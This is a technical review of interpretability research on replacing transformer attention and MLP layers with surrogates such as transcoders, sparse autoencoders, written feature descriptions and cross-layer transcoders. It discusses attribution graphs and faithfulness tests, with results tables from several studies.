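| Attention layers replaced | Tiny, Mamba | Tiny, LSTM | Small, Mamba | Small, LSTM | Base, Mamba | Base, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| 0 to 2 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
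| 3 to 5 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| 6 to 8 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 81.1 | 74.9 |
| 9 to 11 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 79.8 | 74.8 | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| All | 69.5 | 62.7 | 78.3 | 70.5 | 79.7 | 73.8 |

Ren and colleagues attribute the pattern to sparsity. Each patch draws on many others in the early layers but only a few in the late layers, which should make the late layers easier for a sequence model to imitate. The last group was the easiest to replace in all six columns, and replacing it with Mamba did not reduce accuracy.

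The earlier groups fit the account less well. With LSTMs, replacement hurts performance steadily less with depth at every model size. With Mamba, the first group should be the hardest to replace, but the worst group is layers 3 to 5 in the Tiny and Base models and layers 6 to 8 in the Small one. These differences are under a point, so some may be noise, but they don't support a steady relation between sparsity and difficulty.

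Sparsity also increases with depth in these networks, so its effect is hard to separate from that of position. Ren and colleagues therefore varied sparsity directly, using a method that drops the less useful patches as the image passes up through the network. They replaced all the attention layers of the Tiny model and found that the gap between the original and the hybrid shrank as more patches were dropped. This supports their account but does not rule out the idle-layer explanation, because dropping patches also leaves attention with less to do and can weaken the original. In the Small model, dropping 30 percent of patches lowered the original's accuracy from 79.8 to 78.2 percent.

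The finding that layers 9 to 11 can be replaced without hurting performance has the same ambiguity. The experiment compares attention with trained modules but not with removing attention entirely, so those layers may be either simple or unnecessary.

The model with all its layers replaced was trained for the same 50 epochs as the others, although it had four times as many modules to train. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the new modules for 200 epochs and then the whole network for another 100. The Tiny model with LSTMs rose from 62.7 to 73.3 percent, above the original's 72.2. Much of the drop in the table may therefore come from unfinished training. However, the last 100 epochs also let the rest of the network adapt, so the 73.3 percent does not measure how well the LSTMs imitate attention.

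The accuracy lost by replacing a layer also depends on which other layers are replaced. In the table, replacing every attention layer in the Base model with LSTMs gave 73.8 percent accuracy, while replacing only the first three gave 73.4. In the Small model, the losses from replacing each of the four groups separately add up to 26.4 points, but replacing all four together lost only 9.3. The MLP surrogates in Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because each was fitted alone. When surrogates train together, later ones can learn to work with the output of earlier ones, which the original late layers can't do because they are held fixed.

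### Attention layers in language models

Results conflict on how many of a language model's attention layers can be replaced. Takashita (2026), in *Reaching Every Position Without Searching*, replaced some of the 28 attention layers of Qwen3-0.6B with fixed links, in which each position receives information only from itself and one earlier position at a set distance. He trained the new layers for 2,000 steps and, as a control, gave the original attention layers the same training. The unaltered model's loss was 3.75 bits per character.

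| Layers replaced | Fixed links | Attention, same training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.67 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.69 | 3.56 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 3.70 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 3.73 | 3.31 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 3.84 | 3.10 | 0.74 |

By this standard, only two layers could be replaced with almost no penalty. But the penalty grew mostly because the control improved by 0.57 as more of its layers were trained, while the hybrid worsened by 0.14. With eight layers replaced, the hybrid still did slightly better than the unaltered model because it had been trained on similar text. The penalty reflects what the fixed links failed to learn as well as what they failed to preserve. Takashita ran each setting once and varied the number of layers, not their position.

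*Distill-then-Replace* (2026) replaces many more layers by using a more capable surrogate, linear attention, whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text. On particular tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B matched or beat its original performance with up to roughly 12 to 16 of its 28 attention layers replaced. This is probably partly because the test was easier and partly because linear attention still adapts the links between tokens to the input.

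The choice of which layer to replace depends on which others have already been replaced. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) starts from a model in which linear attention has replaced every attention layer, then restores one original layer at a time and measures how much closer the output gets to the original model's. This can rank layers differently from replacing one at a time in an intact model, because a layer that is redundant when the 27 others are intact may be essential once they have been replaced. In *Distill-then-Replace*, choosing ten layers to replace from a fixed list of scores gave lower accuracy than retesting the hybrid after each replacement.

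## Replacing one MLP layer with a transcoder, then with written descriptions

The equations fitted to Qwen2.5's MLP layers were short, but nobody knew what their variables meant. A transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces, but only a few of its hidden units are active on any one token, and researchers hope that each unit responds to something a person can name.

### Modelling a computation or a state

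Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to test transcoders thoroughly. For an MLP layer with input x, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

transcoder(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how active it is, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the output. Training minimises

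‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the local error. The second is a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a larger error. Many later transcoders replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same architecture but a different target, its own input:

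‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

An SAE models the information present at one point in the network, while a transcoder models a computation. An SAE inserted after an MLP layer still needs the original layer to run first, so even a perfect SAE would leave the layer's computation unexplained.

The difference matters for tracing how features affect one another. If feature i belongs to one transcoder and feature j to a later one, the direct contribution of i to j's input is

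zᵢ × (decoderᵢ · encoderⱼ)

For example, if the decoder vector is (1, 2) and the encoder vector is (3, −1), their dot product is 1, and an activation of 4 contributes 4 × 1 = 4. The dot product is the same for every text. The connection between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer runs through the layer's neurons and changes with the input, so a connection found on one text may not hold on another.

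Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections to work out what some features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any text that activated them. One feature received contributions from features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by looking at the texts that activated it most.

### Transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

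Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how readable transcoder and SAE features are. They took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and judged each one without knowing its source. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference small enough to be chance. Of these readable features, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

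The evidence in 2024 suggested that transcoders and SAEs performed about equally well. In three models with up to 1.4 billion weights, transcoders added no more loss than SAEs with similar numbers of active features, and sometimes less. But the researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well or better.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer advantage, partly by adding a linear path from input to output, called a skip connection:

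skip transcoder(x) = W_dec·TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc) + W_skip·x + b_dec

Without a skip connection, a transcoder with 32 active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions. The MLP layers of Pythia 160M output 768 numbers and can respond along many more. The skip connection models the nearly linear part of the layer, and the features model the rest. The linear surrogates in the previous section showed that the nearly linear part can be large.

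To score readability, Paulo and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature from 40 texts that activated it. A language model then used the description in three tests. In detection, it judged whether a text activates the feature, and in fuzzing, whether a highlighted token does. Half the examples in these two tests are positive, so guessing scores 50 percent. In simulation, it predicted how strongly the feature is active at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. The table gives results for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time.

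| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Simulation | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Increase in loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The plain transcoder had more readable features than the SAE but degraded the model slightly more. It had to compute the layer's output, while the SAE received that output and only had to reconstruct it. Adding a skip connection eliminated the extra degradation. In Gemma 2 2B, a skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53 percent and an SAE by 1.60 percent. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, which describes interpretability models for Google's Gemma family, also adopts skip connections because MLP layers may be partly linear.

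None of the readability scores covers the skip connection, which in Pythia 160M is a 768 × 768 matrix of 589,824 numbers with no descriptions. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it to future work. The residual correction in concept bottleneck models had the same drawback.

### Replacing the encoder with descriptions

If a description captures a feature fully, someone who has only the description should be able to predict when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this by running a model on such predictions:

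1. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, on the sixth MLP layer of the 12-layer Pythia 160M.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from texts that activated it.
3. For each new text, Llama 3 Instruct 8B read one description at a time and rated from 0 to 9 how well the last token matched it. The researchers took the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave to each number.
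4. They rescaled the ratings, kept the 32 highest and passed them to the transcoder's decoder.
5. The result replaced the MLP layer's output, and the rest of Pythia predicted the next token.

The written descriptions replaced only the encoder, and the decoder remained a matrix of numbers. Testing one token in each of 10,000 texts still took about 328 million predictions.

Paulo and Belrose compared the damaged model with earlier checkpoints of Pythia, which are copies saved partway through training. They also tried describing only some of the features in words, and repeated the experiment with an SAE on the residual stream after the same layer.

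| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Transcoder replaces the MLP layer | Like a checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data |
| Descriptions replace all transcoder features | Like a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15% of the data, about the same as zero ablation |
| Descriptions replace the best-described fraction | Slightly less damage than setting those features to zero |
| Descriptions replace a random fraction | More damage than zero ablation |
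| SAE replaces the residual stream | Like a checkpoint trained on about 10% of the data |
| Descriptions replace SAE features | About the same as setting them to zero |

Loss improves slowly late in training, so a fall to 25 percent of the training data can correspond to a small increase in loss. In the earlier comparison, a skip transcoder of this size raised the loss by only 0.73 percent. The checkpoint figures are approximate because loss on these texts did not fall steadily during training. The plotted values are medians of the absolute change in loss. Using the median limits the influence of the worst cases, but using the absolute change counts an improvement as damage.

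The comparison with zero ablation is more informative. An encoder that marked every feature as inactive, regardless of the text, would have done almost as well as one that used the 32,768 written descriptions. Paulo and Belrose describe this baseline both as zeroing parts of the transcoder and as zeroing the MLP layer's output, so it is slightly unclear which they used. The two differ if the skip connection stays in place.

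The SAE did more damage than the transcoder even before descriptions were introduced. This is partly because the SAE sits on the residual stream itself, so nothing bypasses it and it has to reproduce everything that later layers use.

### How rare features defeat good descriptions

Paulo and Belrose blame the result mainly on low specificity, the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly marks as inactive. On any token, 32 of the 32,768 features are active and 32,736 are not. With a specificity of 99 percent, the predictor would wrongly activate

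0.01 × 32,736 ≈ 327 features

That is ten times the number that should be active. Keeping only the 32 highest ratings solves the problem only if the true features are rated highest. If the predictor found all 32 true features but rated them no higher than the 327 false ones, only about three of the 32 it kept would be correct.

The measured specificity was about 80 percent, which gives roughly 6,500 false positives. The predictor would need a specificity above 99.9 percent to have fewer false positives than true features.

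Descriptions can score well on the detection test and still fail as replacements because features are active much less often in the running model than in the test. Half the texts in the test activate the feature, whereas an average feature is active on only one token in 1,024 when the model runs. An error rate of 20 percent on inactive examples may therefore look tolerable in the test, but in the running model it produces far more false activations than true ones.

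EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, describes an earlier attempt on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features, around 50 of them active at a time. The predictor correctly identified 90 percent of inactive features, which still left about 13,000 false positives. Accepting only predictions with more than 99.9 percent confidence reduced the number to about 170, but that selection contained a truly active feature only about 1 percent of the time.

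Missing some active features was less harmful. When the researchers used the true activations of only the strongest 20 percent of active features, the KL divergence from the original model was of the same order as with the full SAE. Predicting how strongly a feature was active was harder than predicting whether it was active. Even for features known to be active, predicted and true strengths correlated at only 0.16 to 0.21.

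### What quantile normalization changes

Llama's ratings were also far too high on average. Paulo and Belrose corrected this with quantile normalization, which replaces each rating with the true activation value that has the same rank:

corrected rating = Q_true(rank of the rating)

Here the rank is the fraction of the feature's ratings that are no higher than the one being converted, and Q_true gives the activation value at the same point in the feature's true distribution. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, only about the top 0.1 percent of its ratings convert to activations above zero.

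The correction removes most false positives, but it also removes many true positives. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 tokens, and the predictor gives high ratings to all 10 and to 90 others. After normalization, about 10 high ratings survive. If the ratings don't distinguish the two groups, only about one of those will be correct. The number of active features is now right, but about nine of the ten true activations are lost. Normalization never changes the order of the ratings, so it cannot fix a description that ranks the wrong tokens highest.

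Without the correction, the model performed like one that had barely been trained, and the researchers could not replace even 20 percent of the features with written descriptions while preserving its performance.

The correction needs a lot of data. Paulo and Belrose estimated the true distributions from 10 million tokens but the distributions of ratings from only 10,000, in which an average feature is active about ten times. With 1,000 tokens, the results were much worse. When they took the true distributions from the test texts themselves, the rewritten model did better than zero ablation. A real replacement would not have information about how often each feature was active in the test texts, but the result suggests that part of the failure came from poor calibration, not from the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose expect a similar improvement from 100,000 ratings per feature, which they could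 not afford.

### Descriptions, features and the layer

The best-described features did better than random ones, so the scores measure something useful. Descriptions with higher detection scores had higher specificity and found more of the active tokens. The quality of the descriptions apparently limited performance more than the size of the model reading them, although that model's calibration mattered too. In EleutherAI's earlier work, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version raised the share of active features identified only from 42 to 44 percent. Telling the smaller model each description's score raised the share to 57 or 58 percent, though with somewhat lower specificity than the 70B model.

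Many descriptions are accurate but too broad. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature described as responding to the verb "search" and its variants. The description had a perfect score, yet one of the example texts contained the word "Search" without activating the feature.

Several features can also share one description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features, and 82.1 percent of features shared a label with at least one other. Many of these features came from different layers or models, so their shared labels would not matter when rewriting a single layer. But ten features labelled "she" came from the same place in the same model. A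 predictor that receives only the text and the label has to give all ten the same activation, even when only one is active.

These problems concern the descriptions, and the experiment provides weaker evidence about the MLP layer. The transcoder had already lost part of the layer's function before written descriptions were used, and another transcoder might have features that are easier to describe.

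Replacing the transcoder's encoder with written descriptions also moved the cut from the MLP layer's input to the original text. The encoder receives a vector that already contains the results of the earlier attention and MLP layers. Llama received the text, so to predict a feature correctly it had to work out whatever Pythia's earlier layers had computed. A simple rule applied to the vector, such as "active when this direction exceeds 2", might have no short equivalent in terms of text. The failure therefore does not show that the layer's own computation is complicated.

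### Attempts to improve the descriptions

Paulo and Belrose suggested contrasting each feature with similar ones to make its description more specific. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses similar texts that do not activate a feature to find and revise descriptions that are too broad. McCann proposes a stricter score that tests whether a judge can use the description to separate texts that activate only the chosen feature from texts that activate only a close neighbour. A description that fits both sets of texts equally well would score about 50 percent, even if it was accurate.

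Other methods test descriptions experimentally. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model drafts several descriptions and another writes new texts to test them. The system measures whether those texts activate the feature, then accepts, rejects or revises each description. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a similar cycle of hypothesis, test and revision. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a model to describe a feature from its decoder vector and uses a filtering step to discourage vague descriptions.

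*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a structured language that is more precise than free text, but the resulting descriptions are about as accurate as ordinary ones.

Higher scores alone would be weak evidence of progress. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features that scored above 0.9 for readability but never activated on new texts written to resemble the ones that had activated them, though the way those texts began may explain three cases. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Running the model on the predicted activations is a harder test, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of it with these improved descriptions.

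Another option is to train transcoders whose features are either on or off, so a description no longer has to predict an activation's strength. When Quirke and colleagues did this, the average readability score rose, but so did the added loss. Some of the new features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. The average score was slightly lower than for ordinary transcoders when features were weighted by how often they were active. They suspect that the information once carried by weak activations had moved into these frequent features.

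### Writing a new description for every activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders represent activations with written descriptions instead of a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn a residual-stream vector into a few paragraphs of text and another to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The rebuilt vectors explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance (an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4). Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowers the explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's meaning rather than in a hidden code.

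This task is much easier than Paulo and Belrose's, because the model writing the text is given the activation it has to describe, whereas their predictor had to infer the activations from the input text. Like an SAE, the method describes a state that the original network must first compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no insight into the algorithms a model uses.

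The text also makes many false claims about the input, such as references to a king the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt vector more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the text captured something the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. They changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the change worked cleanly only about half the time. When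 they instead replaced the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

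## Replacing every MLP layer at once and keeping attention

A transcoder for one MLP layer can show what that layer contributes, but a language model's answer usually depends on many layers working in sequence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced all the MLP layers together and kept the original attention layers, first in an 18-layer research model and then in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their method, circuit tracing, uses the resulting hybrid to graph the steps between a prompt and the next token.

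### Features that write to several layers

The simplest design would be a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

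where E(ℓ) is an encoder matrix. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output y(ℓ) adds up contributions from that layer's features and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

where D(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer ℓ. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ)

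The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. The vector dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end. Including its norm keeps training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders. Tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of active features. For example, if c·‖dᵢ‖ is 1, the tanh term is 0.96 for an activation of 2 and 1.00 for an activation of 20.

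Cross-layer features are useful because the residual stream in many models grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying an early signal for later layers to read it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, whereas a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one feature for all of them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The CLT's graph was easier to read, but it omitted a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another, which is an error if the original model contains that loop.

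CLTs also take a lot of compute. A 36-layer model needs 36 + 35 + … + 1 = 666 decoder matrices, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

### Running a model on its surrogates

In the full replacement model, the CLT supplies every MLP output and nothing corrects its errors. The attention layers run as usual on the hybrid's own activations. The largest CLTs had these characteristics:

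| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The CLT for Haiku had three times as many features and still left nearly twice the error.

The 18-layer hybrid matched the original model's top token on about half the prompts. The researchers had selected only prompts that the original answered correctly, so the hybrid got the rest wrong. CLTs did better on this test than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

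Replacing many MLPs can also preserve much of an image generator's output. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Its early blocks have one MLP for the image and another for the text prompt. The researchers trained a per-layer transcoder for each of the 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks and left the other 41 blocks unchanged.

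With transcoders replacing all 32 MLPs at every step, the final image representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original model's over 512 prompts. The pictures kept their composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The same test with the MLPs deleted would show how much of the similarity comes from the transcoders.

### Exact agreement on one prompt

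A hybrid that often gives a different answer is a poor tool for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each position draws from each other position) and its normalization denominators (the numbers by which the model divides the stream to rescale it).
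2. They replace the MLP layers with the CLT.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values. Attention still carries information between positions, but the weights no longer depend on the activations.
4. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the recorded MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

On that prompt, all the local model's activations and outputs now match the original's exactly. This agreement is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because the fourth step guarantees it for any surrogate. If x₀ is the recorded input, then

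surrogate(x₀) + [segment(x₀) − surrogate(x₀)] = segment(x₀)

The equation would hold even if the surrogate always returned zero. Suppose the segment squares its input, the surrogate multiplies its input by 5, and the recorded input is 3. The segment returns 9 and the surrogate returns 15, so the correction is −6 and the corrected surrogate returns exactly 9. If the input then changes to 4, the segment returns 16, but the surrogate with the same correction returns 14.

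Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. The comparison slightly overstates the local model's accuracy, since a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point. In the example, the segment's slope is 6 and the surrogate's is 5, so they respond differently to even a tiny disturbance.

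In the diffusion model, corrections brought the replacement very close to the original. When Mazur and colleagues used a local replacement model at a single denoising step, its similarity to the original was between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the step, and the remaining difference came from rounding. The same transcoders without corrections scored 0.78, although that test used them at all four steps.

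### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Freezing the attention patterns and denominators makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so it is possible to calculate each feature's contribution. An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the likely next tokens, and an error node for each layer and position. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

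A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t. The routes can run directly along the residual stream or through attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For example, if s has an activation of 4, a direct route with weight 0.5 and a route through one head with weight −0.2, it contributes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to t. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

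Error nodes carry the corrections from the fourth step. Each correction is a recorded constant, so these nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and the graph doesn't show how the model produced the correction. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

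### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. Both first take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total entering the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of these normalized weights along it.

The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the answer that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths containing no error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, and averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the answer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the second score as

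completeness = Σ Bᵥ·fᵥ ÷ Σ Bᵥ

where fᵥ is node v's share of input from non-error nodes and Bᵥ is its total influence on the answer, with the answer itself given a weight of 1.

Suppose an answer gets 60 percent of its input from feature A, 30 percent from feature B and 10 percent from an error node. Feature A gets 80 percent of its input from tokens and feature B gets 50 percent, and the rest of their input comes from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63. The completeness score is (0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ 1.9 = 0.81.

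Ameisen and colleagues give these figures beside example graphs for the 18-layer model:

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The two scores come from one prompt and the path lengths from another, so these numbers may not be typical. But CLTs also scored higher on average over a larger set of prompts.

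The CLT's advantage in this table seems to come mostly from shorter paths. With both kinds of transcoder, about four fifths of the input at each step comes from non-error nodes, but a longer path is more likely to reach an error node. If 80 percent of the influence remains after each of the CLT's 2.3 steps, the total remaining is 0.8^2.3 = 0.60, compared with 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the other kind, which keeps 78 percent at each of 3.7 steps. Both results are close to the actual replacement scores. A CLT can therefore score much higher by shortening the paths, even if the original model's own paths are longer.

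A better match to the original model's outputs does not guarantee a higher replacement score either. In a joint report on circuit tracing introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers fine-tuned per-layer transcoders with skip connections so that a hybrid GPT-2 would match the original's outputs more closely. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average FVU barely changed (0.226 to 0.23) and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

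Skip connections lowered reconstruction error in GPT-2 but did not improve replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers, which lowers the replacement score even when the path improves reconstruction. CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically.

Both scores describe influence inside the local replacement model, so neither measures mechanistic faithfulness. A perfect score would mean that no influence in the graph came from error nodes, but the original model might still compute the answer differently.

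### The size of a readable graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, removing the nodes and edges with the least influence on the answer. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. In the graph for one prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym, pruning had these effects (the completeness score counts removed nodes as errors):

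| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

For many prompts, the pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". For the acronym "DAG", for example, they can group three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters.

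Increasing the number of features in a CLT lowers its error but can make this grouping harder. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and individual features in larger CLTs tended to be active on fewer of the prompts.

### Dividing features among the layers

A CLT also needs a way to divide its active features among the layers. Zhuo and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 36 layers. One method activates the same number of features at every layer. Their own method activates the 360 features with the largest expected outputs for each token, whatever layer they belong to. JumpReLU, the method Ameisen and colleagues used, controls the number of active features only indirectly, through the penalty.

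| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Equal number per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Shared total | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU had the largest error but a higher replacement score than the equal division. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to its extra active features, which provide more paths that avoid error nodes. Replacement scores are therefore hard to compare unless the surrogates have similar numbers of active features.

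When every layer had the same number of features, the FVU was 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers and more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Sharing one total across the layers shifted features towards the middle, with an average of 14.4 in layer 16 and only 0.9 in the last layer. This reduced the error in 27 layers and increased it in the last nine.

The layers that are hardest to reconstruct may not be the ones where errors affect the output most. In Tan and colleagues' experiment on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the middle MLP layers were the easiest to replace without raising the loss. The two studies used different models and surrogates, but the contrast suggests that dividing features by their effect on the output could give a different result from dividing them to minimise reconstruction error. Zhuo and colleagues do not report how closely the hybrid's outputs match the original's.

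They also excluded tokens with exceptionally large activations from training and evaluation. Almost all of these were the first token of a text, where massive activations typically arise, so the error figures don't measure how well the CLT reproduces such activations.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

Each path in a graph is a hypothesis about the original model. If feature A excites feature B, and B raises the probability of a word, then suppressing A should weaken B and make the word less likely. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation and calculate the resulting change in its output over a range of layers. They apply those changes to the original model's MLP outputs in that range and let the later layers run normally.

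One test used the sum 36 + 59 in Haiku. The graph had one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the paths are separate, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 instead should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

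In a broader test, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. This is good evidence that the graphs pick out important connections, but the test compared only the sizes of effects, not whether a feature excited or suppressed another. Also, direct effects are almost certain to match the predictions, because the researchers insert a known vector, the target feature reads a known direction, and the attention patterns stay frozen. Only indirect effects, which pass through intermediate features, are a demanding test, and the correlation may combine direct and indirect effects.

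In the case studies, setting features to zero was often too weak to change the answer, so the researchers used negative multiples of the features' original values. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm that an effect exists, but the results are weaker evidence of how strong it normally is.

The most general test disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. Their cosine similarity was about 0.8 after one layer and fell gradually with depth. The sizes of the changes diverged much more, possibly because the local model's normalization denominators are frozen and cannot rescale a disturbance as the original's would.

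The largest CLTs, which reconstructed the MLP outputs best, were slightly less faithful in direction and considerably less faithful in magnitude. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities, so the CLTs' higher replacement scores did not come with a matching gain in mechanistic faithfulness.

Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features while FLUX generated complete images. They replaced only the MLPs containing those features with transcoders. In the graphs, the text prompt's share of the influence fell from 90 percent at the first denoising step to 5 percent at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72 percent of images when done during the first two steps and from none when done during the last two.

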